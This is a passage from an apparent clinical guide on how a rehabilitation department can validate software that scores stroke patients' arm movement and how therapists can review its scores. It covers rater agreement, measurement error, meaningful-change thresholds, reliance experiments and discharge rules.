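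Both therapists should work from the same manual. Hervé-Colas and colleagues found that even experienced assessors differed on details such as how strictly to interpret full elbow extension. Their 2026 manual settles these points, and they direct readers to free instructional videos on the University of Gothenburg's website. If the developer's therapists followed an older manual, some disagreements with the software will come from differences between the manuals rather than from software errors. Reading the manual may not be enough preparation. In AVERT-DOSE, a trial with 258 assessors in seven countries, about 70% still needed more training to reach 90% scoring accuracy after a manual, an instructional video and two practice patients.

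Wiesner and colleagues used well-prepared assessors, a physician and a physiotherapist who had each attended a four-hour course at least twice and tested at least 50 patients. For the total arm score, their intraclass correlation was 0.98. On individual items, across the arm and the leg, median agreement was only 77% and median weighted kappa was 0.69. These are some of the arm items:

| Item | Agreement | Weighted kappa |
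| --- | --- | --- |
| Biceps reflex | 98% | 0.00 |
| Speed of arm movement | 96% | 0.98 |
| Hand to lower back | 88% | 0.87 |
| Lifting the arm forward to 90° | 56% | 0.59 |
| Turning the shoulder outward | 44% | 0.51 |

The first row is correct, although it looks like a misprint. The assessors disagreed about the biceps reflex in one patient out of 50. If one assessor gave all 50 patients the same score and the other gave that score to 49, chance alone would also produce 98% agreement, so kappa is zero. For an item like this, readers can learn almost nothing about the assessors from kappa. The shoulder items are a real problem, and Wiesner and colleagues suggest that a single camera angle made it hard to judge movements in several directions.

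Disagreement between therapists limits how accurate software can appear. Suppose two therapists are equally accurate, make errors independently, and agree on 77% of items. Each is then right about 87% of the time, so a perfect program would match either therapist on only about 87% of items. If a vendor reports 95% item agreement with one therapist, the department should ask whether the therapist saw the software's scores first, or whether the patients were unusually easy to score.

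### Therapists agree less on how a movement looks

Judging compensation is harder than judging whether the patient completed a movement. In *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke*, 22 experienced therapists watched videos of seven patients drinking from a glass. They rated compensation for each body part in each phase of the movement on a slider from 0 to 100, then repeated the ratings at least two weeks later.

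The intraclass correlations between therapists ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 for the five phases, but were only 0.49 for smoothness and 0.40 for coordination between joints. With seven patients, even the higher figures are very uncertain. For example, the interval for the reaching phase runs from 0.44 to 1. The drinking phase had the highest reliability, but in 73% of its pairs of ratings the therapist gave a 0 both times. The therapists may have agreed mostly that there was no compensation, which is useful but doesn't show that they can grade compensation when it is present.

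The researchers concluded that developers should not train software on such ratings unless the therapists have had specific training and calibration. For their own system, they plan to combine trained therapists' ratings with three-dimensional motion capture. They also suggest asking whether compensation is present before asking how severe it is, and a department could easily do the same. If the two local therapists can't agree on smoothness, the test cannot show whether the software scores it correctly, so the department should leave smoothness out of the intended use.

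### Item by item, then by subgroup

For each item, staff should make a table of the software's scores (0, 1 or 2) against the reference scores. The reference can be the score the two therapists agree on after discussion, as long as staff also keep the original scores. The table shows the direction of the errors, as well as problems that can't be seen in a single percentage, such as software that never gives a 0 for finger movement. Near the end of therapy, scoring ten patients 2 instead of 1 is a bigger worry than making ten errors split evenly between too high and too low.

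*Clinical validation of automated depth camera-based measurement of the Fugl-Meyer assessment* (2024) shows why checking the total score is not enough. The tool scored 95 hospital inpatients using force sensors and a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in the image. Most patients completed the assessment without a therapist stepping in. The force items had relatively low validity, and the software estimated reflex scores by regression because a camera cannot tap a tendon to test them. A tool whose total score has excellent validity could therefore still disappoint a department that mainly wanted to monitor grip strength.

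Next, staff should compare the software's errors across groups of patients. *Evaluating Equity in AI-Supported Functional Assessment* (2026) reports such a comparison, involving 90 people with chronic stroke and 96 therapists. According to *On Agreeing with AI*, a critical essay on a programme evaluation blog, motion sensors and a depth camera measured the patients while therapists rated the same tasks. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.68 for the symmetry of leg movement to 0.79 for speed. The software scored patients higher than the therapists did in every domain, by 1.8 to 2.9 points on average. The gap was larger for older patients and those with less recent strokes, and smaller for those with more severe impairment.

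These results are a good reason to check older patients separately, but weak evidence that such software generally overrates them. The essay points out that the study converted the sensor readings to the therapists' scale by matching the lowest and highest readings to its ends. One unusually fast walker would then lower everybody else's speed score, so the average gap depends partly on who was in the sample. The subgroup analysis also seems to have used 186 rows, the number of patients plus therapists, although each row should describe a patient rated by a therapist.

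In the essay, the therapists' ratings run from 0 to 10, but the minimal detectable changes are 10.7 to 13.6 points, which is more than a score on that scale could change. Either the final scores were on a longer scale or some of the numbers are wrong.

The essay's main objection is that the study treats therapists' scores as correct. It cites research in which eleven intensive-care consultants rated the severity of the same 60 patients and agreed poorly (kappa 0.383). If software and therapists disagree more about older patients, the therapists could be the ones who are wrong. The objection is fair, and it applies to any acceptance test that uses only therapists' scores. Where a subgroup shows a large gap, a department can add another measure, such as motion capture or how the patients are managing three months later. Until it knows whether the software or the therapists are right, it should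 not use the software alone for that group.

The study did not compare patients by race or income, and a department with 50 test patients can't compare many groups either. If the differences between the software and the reference have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average difference for a group of ten patients is uncertain by about 3 points either way, and for a group of 30 by about 1.5. Agreement on a single item is much more uncertain, by about 26 percentage points either way with ten patients. A department that is seriously worried about a group should recruit more people from it at the start.

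### How a high correlation hides a constant bias

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores a constant gap between them. In this example, with invented scores for six patients, the software is always too generous:

| Patient | Therapists' score | Software's score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14 | 18 | +4 |
| B | 23 | 28 | +5 |
| C | 31 | 34 | +3 |
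| D | 38 | 43 | +5 |
| E | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| F | 56 | 60 | +4 |

The correlation is 0.998, although the software is wrong about every patient. An intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which does penalise bias, is still 0.97, because a 4-point gap is small compared with the differences between these patients.

A Bland–Altman plot makes the bias easy to see. For each patient, staff plot the average of the two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. The points would scatter around zero if the software had no bias, but here they scatter around +4. The limits of agreement are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and should contain about 95% of the differences. Here they run from about 2.2 to 5.8 points.

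A constant bias matters most when a score has to pass a cut-off, or when a therapist does one test and the software does the next. If a therapist scored a patient at week 2 and this software scored them at month 3, the patient's score would rise by 4 points even if they moved no better. If the software does both tests, the bias cancels out.

Points on the plot may also slope, because prediction models often pull high and low scores towards the middle. Weak patients then look better than they are, and strong patients look worse. This error doesn't cancel out when staff subtract one score from another. If the software shrinks differences by 20%, a real gain of 10 points appears as 8, however carefully staff repeat the test.

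The depth-camera study reports a coefficient of 0.960 for the total score. The study calculated both ordinary and intraclass correlations, and its abstract doesn't specify which this is, so a buyer has to check the full results. An ordinary correlation can be 0.960 however large the constant bias is. If the coefficient is an intraclass correlation, the buyer still needs to know whether it measures absolute agreement. Even absolute agreement can be high when every score is wrong, as with the six invented patients.

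The buyer should also ask whether the 0.960 was calculated on patients whose data were not used to train the models, since the abstract describes one group of 95 patients and no separate test group. Whichever kind of coefficient it is, it compares the software with a reference and does not measure how much the software's score would vary if the same patient were assessed again on another day.

### Fixing the pass mark

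Staff should choose the pass mark before they see any results, because people who have already bought the cameras tend to accept almost any result. A useful starting point is the maximum discrepancy of 3 points between assessors that Hervé-Colas and colleagues suggest for future trials. In earlier reliability studies, more than 80% of total scores agreed to within 3 points.

Software whose scores correlate highly with the reference may still not meet this requirement. If the patients' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the software has no bias, a correlation of 0.96 means that the differences between the software's scores and the reference scores have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Only a little over half of the patients would then have a software score within 3 points of their reference score.

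If 40 of 50 patients are within 3 points, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89% because of chance. To be reasonably confident that it exceeds 80%, a department needs 46 of 50. Two good therapists scoring the same patients might well agree less often than that, so a larger sample is better if the department can manage it. With 200 patients, 172 would be enough.

A plan for 200 patients might contain these pass marks, all of them assumed for illustration:

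| Check | Pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Average difference from the reference total | No more than 2 points |
| Patients within 3 points of the reference total | At least 172 of 200, counting missing scores as failures |
| Each item | Agreement with each therapist at most 10 percentage points below the therapists' agreement with each other |
| Each subgroup of at least 30 | Average difference no more than 3 points |

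The item rule is based on how well two therapists agree, so the software doesn't need to reach 90% on shoulder rotation, where agreement between therapists is only 44%. But an item with such poor agreement between therapists shouldn't influence anyone's treatment, even if the software passes.

### Random error in one patient's score

Passing the acceptance test shows that the software scores patients roughly as therapists do. To interpret a change, staff also need the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the typical random error in one score:

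SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of scores in the group used to estimate the reliability coefficient. Taking the coefficient from one group and the SD from another can make the SEM badly wrong. With an assumed SD of 15 FMA points and an assumed reliability of 0.96, the SEM is 15 × √(1 − 0.96), or 3.0 points.

A change has random error from both tests. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the typical error in the change is √2 times the SEM, or 4.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the minimal detectable change (MDC), a threshold that random error alone would exceed, in either direction, only 5% of the time:

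MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM = 1.96 × 1.414 × 3.0 ≈ 8.3 points

Our patient gained 6 points between week 2 and month 3. With this MDC, her true change could be from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 14. She more likely improved than not, but her FMA scores alone don't establish it.

The figures from Wiesner and colleagues give a similar result despite the higher reliability, because their patients' arm scores varied more. The standard deviation, estimated from the quartiles, was roughly 20 points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.98, this gives an SEM of 2.8 and an MDC of 7.8. Both assessors watched the same recording, so these values leave out any day-to-day variation in the patient.

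Published MDCs for the arm section vary widely, from 3.2 points (by a slightly more lenient definition) to 13 in the table compiled by Hervé-Colas and colleagues. The variation depends partly on who does the testing. A single Taiwanese study in the table reports an MDC of 5 points when the same assessor repeats the test in chronic stroke, and 13 when different assessors test patients at an earlier stage. *Movement Component Analysis of Reaching Strategies in Individuals With Stroke* reports a between-assessor MDC of 13.1 out of 57 for the ARAT, which is proportionally even larger.

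Software applies the same rules every time, so it removes the variation between assessors that can make the MDC so large. It can't remove variation in the patient, the camera or the room. A vendor who runs the same video twice will get the same score and could truthfully report a reliability of 1, but that figure would be useless because it leaves out these other sources of variation.

A department can measure the SEM without a reliability coefficient. Staff test stable patients twice within about a week, using the full set-up each time. People more than a year past their stroke are one suitable group. The SEM is the standard deviation of the differences between the two tests, divided by √2, so a standard deviation of 4.2 points gives an SEM of 3.0. The average difference should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than random error is changing the scores.

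### How large a gain has to be to matter

Researchers often compare a patient's gain with a minimal clinically important difference (MCID) of about 5 points on the arm section of the FMA. *Long-term electromyography-based virtual reality training for chronic upper-limb motor paralysis after stroke*, from September 2026, still uses 5.25. The figure comes from a 2012 American study by Page and colleagues of 146 people with chronic stroke and mild to moderate arm weakness, and it is less reliable than its wide use suggests.

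An MCID is supposed to be the smallest change that matters to the patient. Page and colleagues instead relied on therapists' ratings and used a large improvement, at least 50%, as the benchmark. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago that keeps a database of clinical measures, lists the MCID as 4.25 points when therapists rated grasping and 5.25 when they rated releasing. For overall arm function, the table by Hervé-Colas and colleagues gives 5 points.

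FMA gains also separated improved from unimproved patients poorly. For overall arm function, the area under the curve was 0.65. This means that if we randomly pick one patient whom the therapist rated as improved and one whom the therapist did not, the improved patient will have the larger FMA gain 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab also lists an MDC of 5.2 points, from a study of 14 patients. It is easy to confuse with the 5.25, but it measures random error, not whether the patient benefits.

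The threshold is also specific to chronic stroke. Hervé-Colas and colleagues list thresholds of 7 points for days 3 to 10 after a stroke, 4 for days 10 to 28 and 7 for days 28 to 90, based on what patients considered meaningful. Our patient's gain of 6 points falls between the last two. *Maraviroc for Stroke Recovery (MASTER)*, a drug trial protocol, uses 12.4 points for moderately severe strokes at the subacute stage, and her gain would look trivial by that standard. There is little evidence for a threshold in severe weakness. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Safety of the Electroencephalogram-Based Brain-Machine Interface Rehabilitation System* notes that nobody has established one, and Hiragami, Inoue and Harada based their estimate for moderate to severe weakness on 14 patients.

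A department that must choose a threshold should use one derived from patients at the same stage and severity as its own, and ask its own patients whether the change made a difference to them. A single 5-point rule for everyone is hard to defend, and with a minimal detectable change of 8.3 points, one test before and one after can't reliably detect a 5-point gain.

### False plateaus

Suppose a patient's arm has truly improved by 5 points, and the SEM is 3.0 as before. The measured change is 5 points plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4.2. For about 12% of patients with this real gain, the error would be −5 or lower, so the measured change would be zero or negative and they would appear to have stopped improving or got worse.

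The table gives the chances for other true gains, and for averaging four tests at each end:

| True gain | Shows no gain or a loss, one test at each end | Exceeds the MDC of 8.3, one test at each end | Shows no gain or a loss, four tests at each end | Exceeds the MDC of 4.2, four tests at each end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 24% | 11% | 8% | 29% |
| 5 points | 12% | 22% | 1% | 65% |
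| 8 points | 3% | 47% | under 0.1% | 96% |

A program that calls every change below the minimal detectable change (MDC) a plateau is much worse than one that checks for a gain of zero. It would miss the gain in 78% of patients who had truly gained 5 points. The MDC protects against mistaking noise for change, but a measured change below it does not prove that the patient has stopped changing.

Frequent testing makes false plateaus more common if the software compares each test only with the previous one. If a patient gains 1 point a week, a weekly comparison shows no gain or a loss 41% of the time. Fitting a line through all the tests uses the data better. Conversely, a patient who has stopped improving will show a gain of at least 5 points about 12% of the time, and could stay in treatment that no longer helps.

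Averaging reduces random error because the errors partly cancel. Averaging four independent tests halves the SEM to 1.5 points and lowers the MDC to about 4.2. A true gain of 5 points would just exceed this MDC, but the table shows that the measured gain would still fall below it about a third of the time.

The tests have to be independent, and four recordings on one morning aren't, because all four will be low if the patient slept badly. If half of the error variance comes from the day itself, four tests on the same day reduce the SEM only to about 2.4 and the MDC to 6.6. Spreading the tests over several days works better, unless the patient is recovering so fast that the tests measure different stages of recovery.

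### Errors that averaging does not remove

If every test is wrong in the same direction, their average is wrong too. Practice can cause this, because patients learn what the test requires and may score higher the second time even if their arm has not improved. Wiesner and colleagues avoided this by having both assessors score the same recording, but a department that measures change has to repeat the test. Hervé-Colas and colleagues recommend one to three attempts at each item, and software should apply the same limit every time. A practice session before the first test that counts would help, especially for patients who have never followed recorded instructions in front of a camera.

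Home recordings have a different problem, which is missing data. *Telerehabilitation robotics for upper limb rehabilitation after stroke (TRUST)*, the protocol for a trial of robot therapy at home, sets its threshold for success at 75% of prescribed sessions. A programme could meet this target with a quarter of its data missing. Patients may skip sessions when they are tired or in pain, and the missing scores would often have been their worst.

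A patient who scores 40 on good days and 32 on bad days, with a quarter of her days bad, averages 38. If she completes every session in week 6 but skips the bad days in week 12, her average rises to 40 although her arm has not changed. Software that fills a gap by repeating the last score can hide a real change, because it draws a flat line. The display should leave the gap visible and show how many sessions each average includes, and a therapist should ask why the patient missed the others.

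Moving the camera between visits can also make a patient seem to have improved. If a patient leans her trunk 10 cm forward to reach a cup, a camera directly to her side records the full 10 cm, but one at 45 degrees records only about 7 cm. A program that measures lean in the flat image would record a 30% reduction in compensation if the camera moved from the first position to the second. Wiesner and colleagues specified camera heights and distances in writing, which is sensible for any department that plans to compare videos from different months. *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke* tested only one camera position and could not determine how much the position affected the therapists' ratings.

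In a clinic, tape on the floor prevents most variation in camera angle. At home, the software should check the angle before it starts and store it with the score. If the camera has to move permanently, staff can film a few stable patients from both positions on the same day and plot the differences in their scores. After an update that changes the scoring, they should compare the old and new versions in the same way, because the update could change a patient's score even if the patient hasn't changed.

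## How a clinician should review one software judgement

An acceptance test measures how often a program is wrong, but not which of today's scores are wrong. The clinician has to find those by reviewing each judgement and accepting or changing it. In experiments, therapists and doctors accepted some wrong judgements and rejected some correct ones. Review can therefore add errors as well as remove them, and it helps only if it removes more than it adds.

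### Trust and reliance

Trust is the therapist's belief that the software will help her, while reliance is what she does with its output. A therapist who distrusts a program may still accept its scores because she has ten more patients to see. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A staff survey showing that everyone trusts the software is therefore not evidence that review is working.

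Two rates describe the mistakes a reviewer can make:

Over-reliance = wrong judgements accepted / all wrong judgements

Under-reliance = correct judgements rejected / all correct judgements

Suppose a therapist reviews 50 scores, of which 10 are wrong. If she accepts 4 of the wrong scores and rejects 2 of the 40 correct ones, her over-reliance is 40% and her under-reliance is 5%. The software's log would show only that she agreed with 42 of the 50 scores, so calculating either rate requires reference scores.

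The therapist may have made some of the same mistakes before she saw the software's scores. If she had already written down 3 of those 4 wrong scores, the software changed her mind only once. Ten of the experiments in the review would count all four cases as over-reliance. Ten others count only cases where the person and the software disagreed at first. The first method shows how many errors the reviewer misses, and the second shows how many the software caused.

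How much clinicians trust software affects how much they rely on it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked 20 doctors to diagnose 30 written cases each. For each case, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When they had first disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct AI diagnoses they had first disagreed with, compared with 40% when it was higher.

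These doctors found out after every case whether the AI had been right. A therapist who reviews arm scores seldom gets that feedback, so her trust could drift further from the software's accuracy.

### An early experiment with seven therapists

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested how seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years of experience, and ten laypeople relied on AI in stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They judged the range of motion and whether the patient compensated, then saw the software's score with an explanation and gave a final answer.

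Each participant judged eight cases with one kind of explanation and eight with another. Lee and Chew chose each set so that the software was right in three cases and wrong in five.

In one condition, the explanation was a chart highlighting the three measurements that most influenced the score and comparing the patient's weak and strong arms on each. The other condition added counterfactual explanations, short texts describing what would have to change for the software to give a different score. In one example, the score would fall from 2 to 0 if a shoulder value dropped to 0.65 and an elbow value to 0.19, but few therapists would know what an elbow value of 0.19 looks like in a patient.

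| | Highlighted features | Features plus counterfactuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapists' loss of F1 after wrong outputs | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople's loss of F1 after wrong outputs | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Therapists' time per decision | 49 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Trust rating out of 100, all participants | 74 | 45 |

F1, scored here from 0 to 100, measures accuracy by taking account of both false alarms and misses. The losses are relative to the participants' own first judgements, so both groups did worse after seeing a wrong output than they had done alone. With the chart alone, participants gave the software a trust rating of 74, although it was right in only 37.5% of cases.

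Lee and Chew report that counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance by 21% compared with highlighted features. But that figure is the drop in all wrong decisions, including rejections of correct outputs (29 fewer out of 136). The therapists alone made 5 fewer wrong decisions out of 56. With counterfactuals, they accepted 11 fewer wrong outputs but rejected 6 more correct ones.

This trade-off was worthwhile only because most of the outputs were wrong. The therapists saw 35 wrong outputs and 21 right ones in each condition. With counterfactual explanations, they accepted 31 percentage points fewer of the wrong outputs and rejected 29 points more of the right ones. If the same changes applied to 1,000 judgements with 58 errors, the therapists would catch 18 more errors and overturn 269 more correct scores. They would probably reject far fewer scores once they noticed that the software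 was usually right, so 269 is not a realistic forecast. But we can't conclude from this experiment that counterfactual explanations would help with accurate software.

The counts are also hard to reconcile with the F1 losses. On wrong outputs, the therapists' final answers differed by 31 percentage points between the two conditions, yet their F1 losses differed by only 5.8 points. The comparison is rough because F1 isn't the same as the share of correct answers, but it suggests that much of the difference existed before the therapists saw the software's output.

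The sample was very small, and all the videos came from 15 stroke survivors doing one exercise. An output counted as wrong if it disagreed with a single expert therapist. Therapists spent 21 seconds longer on each decision when they had counterfactuals, and the extra time may have helped as much as the counterfactuals did. The safest conclusion is that software can mislead experienced therapists even after they have made their own judgement.

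### Introducing therapists to the software with examples

Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested whether therapists rely on software more appropriately if they first learn where it does well (*Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*). For each new recording, their system finds similar recordings in the training data, five by default. For each of these, it shows the patient's condition, how well the model scored the patient and how far therapists agreed.

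Sixteen therapists judged eight cases with these examples and eight without. Both sets also had highlighted features, and half the outputs in each were wrong. The table gives the therapists' F1 before and after they saw the software's output:

| | Features only | Examples plus features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| Wrong outputs | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |
| All cases | 81 → 78 | 86 → 84 |

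Wrong outputs lowered the therapists' scores by 11 points without examples and by 7 points with them. However, the therapists' unaided scores on those cases also differed by 7 points between the two conditions. The cases may have been easier in the condition with examples, or the therapists may have learned something about scoring from the examples.

Therapists' final decisions were right 89.6% of the time with examples and 88.9% without, a difference of about one decision in 128. The difference is 0.7 points in the paper's table but 2.7 in its discussion. With examples, therapists took 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60, although this seems to leave out the time they spent studying the examples.

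Example-based introductions are sensible but have little evidence behind them so far. Therapists seem to want something like them. In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students, who wanted benchmarks, information on the system's practical benefits and a chance to try it, as well as the usual accuracy figures. A department can provide much of this from its own acceptance test. New users could score ten recordings, including several that the software got wrong, and then compare their scores with the software's and the reference scores.

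### Explanations, stated confidence and order

Agreement between therapists does not by itself show that explanations work, because therapists can agree when they have all accepted the same wrong score. Earlier research sometimes treated agreement as a sign that explanations work. *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020) reported that agreement rose from an F1 of 0.66 with video alone to 0.71 when therapists also saw a predicted score and an analysis of the patient's movement. In the experiment by Lee and Chew, highlighted features raised agreement slightly among therapists, and much more among laypeople, even when the output was wrong.

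More recent reviews give little reason to expect explanations alone to help much. Raees and Papangelis list highlighted features, similar examples and displays of the software's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. *From Explanation to Clinical Feasibility* (Liu and Mohd Sharef, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covers 74 studies of AI for stroke. It reports that explanations were stable across populations but unstable for individual patients, which is a serious problem for a therapist assessing one patient.

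Reasons to doubt the software's answer may help a clinician review it more than reasons to accept it. In further experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, the AI gave one or two reasons its answer might be wrong whenever a participant reported high trust. Over-reliance at those moments fell by 10–23% across the experiments with doctors and laypeople. The benefit was smaller when the AI gave such reasons every time. Giving doctors explanations that supported the AI's answer in every case made them less accurate overall.

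A clinic can't easily copy this method, because it would have to ask therapists about their trust after every score. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from participants' behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately. Rehabilitation software could use a simpler version that shows a warning where errors are most common. For example, it could display a prompt beside an ARAT score of 3 to check whether the patient's back stayed against the chair.

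The software's stated confidence is not a sufficient safeguard either. In the diagnosis experiment, the simulated AI's confidence was well calibrated, and the doctors saw it each time. When their trust in the AI was high, they still accepted about a quarter of the wrong diagnoses they had at first disagreed with.

The evidence on when to show clinicians the AI's answer is more encouraging. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI support for clinicians who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings. The results were most reliable when clinicians saw the AI's answer and explanation later, as a quality-control step, though this took more time. The study measured accuracy against the same standard that developers had used to train the AI, which could make following the AI look better than it was.

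Raees and Papangelis also report benefits from cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting advice, for example by giving their own answer first. However, 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used laypeople, who may respond differently from therapists.

### A review procedure and its evidence

The following procedure is a reasonable way to review one score, but no experiment described here tested all of it together:

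| Step | What the therapist does | Direct evidence in rehabilitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Judge first | Scores the recording while the software's score is hidden | Therapists did this in both Lee experiments, but neither compared it with seeing the software's score first |
| 2. Watch the recording | Watches the whole movement before changing or accepting a score | Viewing times only, with no measure of errors caught |
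| 3. Check confidence and input quality | Looks for low confidence, hidden body parts and a moved camera | None in these experiments |
| 4. Look for compensation | Watches again for the trunk, shoulder and grip | Studies of how well therapists agree, but no test of whether this step catches software errors |
| 5. Record the reason | Writes why she accepted or changed the score | None in these experiments |

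The software should save the therapist's first score before it displays its own. In both Lee experiments, wrong outputs lowered therapists' accuracy even after they had committed to an answer, so judging first does not prevent over-reliance. But the saved score lets the department see when the software changed the therapist's mind, and it gives her a partly independent judgement to compare with the software's.

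Watching the recording takes time that the software was perhaps supposed to save. In the 2020 study, therapists spent 82 seconds on the video with a predicted score and 79 seconds without one. They spent another 16 seconds on the predicted score itself, so the whole assessment took longer. Ahmed and Rikakis report that the outside clinicians who reviewed xAARA's assessments took about 2.5 minutes per task. At that rate, all 19 ARAT tasks would take about 48 minutes. A department without that much time should decide in advance which scores to review properly, because asking therapists to skim everything encourages them to just click "agree".

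The therapist should look more closely at a judgement when the software reports low confidence, but she should still check it when the reported confidence is high, particularly if the developer has not published a calibration table. To check input quality, she should confirm that the cameras recorded the arm, trunk and object throughout the movement, that no helper touched the arm, and that the cameras stood in the same place as last time. If she cannot see the trunk in the recording, she should repeat the test or mark the score as unusable, whatever confidence the software reports.

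The reviewer should watch the recording separately for compensation, which is hard for both software and therapists to assess. In the experiment by Lee and Chew, the model's F1 was 93 for range of motion but only 79 for compensation. The therapists who annotated xAARA's recordings agreed well on whole-task scores, with a kappa of 0.75, but less well on what was wrong with the movement, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.67 for groups of movement-quality problems. As in the acceptance test, the reviewer should decide whether compensation is present before she grades it.

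The software's explanation cannot replace watching the patient move. The range-of-motion model in the Lee experiments used joint angles and the positions of the head, shoulder, elbow and wrist. A chart of its three most important features might look normal even if the patient leaned her whole body.

The therapist should record a reason when she agrees with the software as well as when she overrides it. If only overrides require an explanation, agreeing becomes the quicker choice on a busy day. One sentence on what she saw and when is enough. The record will also help later auditors and anyone who has to establish who was responsible for a decision.

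Suppose that at month 3 the software gives our patient a 3 for lifting the wooden block, with 92% confidence. Her therapist, who watched the recording with the software's score hidden, also gave a 3 because the block reached the shelf in four seconds. The recording is clear, and when the therapist watches it again, looking only at the trunk, she sees the patient's back leave the chair near the end of the lift. She changes the score and writes: "3 changed to 2. Back leaves chair at 3 seconds, side camera." Comparing her first score with the software's would not have revealed the error, because both had made it.

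### How many errors review removes

At xAARA's reported error rate, 58 of every 1,000 judgements would be wrong and 942 correct. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones and replace them with the right score, but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct ones.

- The reviewers catch about 35 wrong judgements and miss 23.
- They turn 19 correct judgements into wrong ones.
- The final record contains 23 + 19 = 42 errors.

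Review has reduced the errors from 58 to 42. At 2.5 minutes per judgement, it has taken nearly 42 hours, or about 2.6 hours for each error removed. That may be worthwhile when a score influences whether therapy ends, but it is a lot of time to spend choosing next week's exercises.

The result depends on both assumed rates, as the number of errors left in 1,000 judgements shows:

| Wrong judgements caught | Reviewers overturn 0.5% of correct ones | Reviewers overturn 2% | Reviewers overturn 5% |
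| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 16 | 30 | 59 |
| 60% | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| 40% | 40 | 54 | 82 |
| 20% | 51 | 65 | 94 |

If reviewers overturn 2% of correct judgements and catch fewer than about 32% of the errors, the department's record would be more accurate without review. If they overturn 5% of correct judgements, review makes the record slightly less accurate even when they catch four out of five errors.

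For overrides to do more good than harm, more than half of them have to be right. A department can check this by asking another therapist to score the overridden recordings without seeing either earlier score. This check doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

The therapists in the experiment by Lee and colleagues would fail this test if they behaved the same way with more accurate software. When given examples, they rejected about 90% of the wrong outputs but also about 11% of the right ones. Applied to the 1,000 judgements, those rates would leave about 111 errors, nearly twice as many as before review. Half the outputs in the experiment were wrong, so the therapists had good reason to be suspicious. In a clinic, they would probably overturn fewer correct scores and miss more errors.

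As their attention falls, reviewers may catch fewer errors but still overturn correct scores out of habit or haste. The number of errors then moves to a lower row of the table and can exceed 58. Or they may stop reviewing and click "agree", which adds no errors but catches none. A reviewer who properly examines a random half of the judgements and accepts the rest unseen would leave 50 errors. One who accepts everything would leave all 58, while the department still believes that a clinician has checked each score.

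Reviewing only some judgements can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Suppose the software could identify 200 doubtful judgements that contained 40 of the 58 errors. With the original rates of 60% and 2%, reviewers would catch 24 errors and add 3. The record would then contain 37 errors, fewer than after a full review, because reviewers would leave most of the correct scores alone. The work would take about 8 hours. As with any deferral rule, the department should check in its acceptance test that the errors fall among the flagged cases.

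### Loss of skill

All these calculations assume that reviewers still score as well as they did when the software was introduced. Their scoring might get worse if they do less of it themselves. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines two effects that a study would have to separate.

The habituation effect is the difference in results between people who get the software's help after long use and people who get it for the first time. It would show, for example, whether therapists gradually stop checking the software. To measure the skilling effect, researchers take the software away from experienced users and compare their results with those of people who never had it. If the experienced users do worse, they have lost skill.

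Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some clinicians always use the software, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times. They describe how to measure skill loss but do not report how large it is. Of the 274 trials of algorithm assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. The Lee experiments can't measure such changes in rehabilitation, because each therapist judged only 16 cases.

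A department can monitor its own therapists on a small scale. Each month, every therapist could score ten recordings with the software switched off, and staff could compare the results with reference scores. Ten scores are too few to judge anyone, but after a year each therapist would have 120. If a therapist matched the reference 87% of the time, chance could shift that figure by about 6 percentage points either way. A larger fall would be a reason for retraining.

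Scoring a recording before seeing the software's score may also help the therapist keep her skill, because she still practises on every recording she reviews. If a department shows the software's score immediately to save time, its therapists lose this practice, and the department should schedule more unaided scoring to replace it.

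## Setting the rule for discharge

A discharge rule has to cover everything a patient needs to manage at home, not only movement. Otherwise, a therapist could correct every movement score and still send a patient home too early. The rule also has to set an acceptable risk of error, since any rule that discharges people will sometimes discharge someone who isn't ready.

### What a movement score leaves out

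To be safe at home, our patient has to take the right tablets and be able to get help if she falls. NICE's *Recommendations* on stroke rehabilitation list what hospital staff should tell the community team, including her cognitive and emotional needs, her carers' needs, whether she can manage her medicines, and whether she has the mental capacity to decide about the move. Staff should also go with her on a home visit, unless she can show her abilities in another way, such as by preparing meals and looking after herself on the unit.

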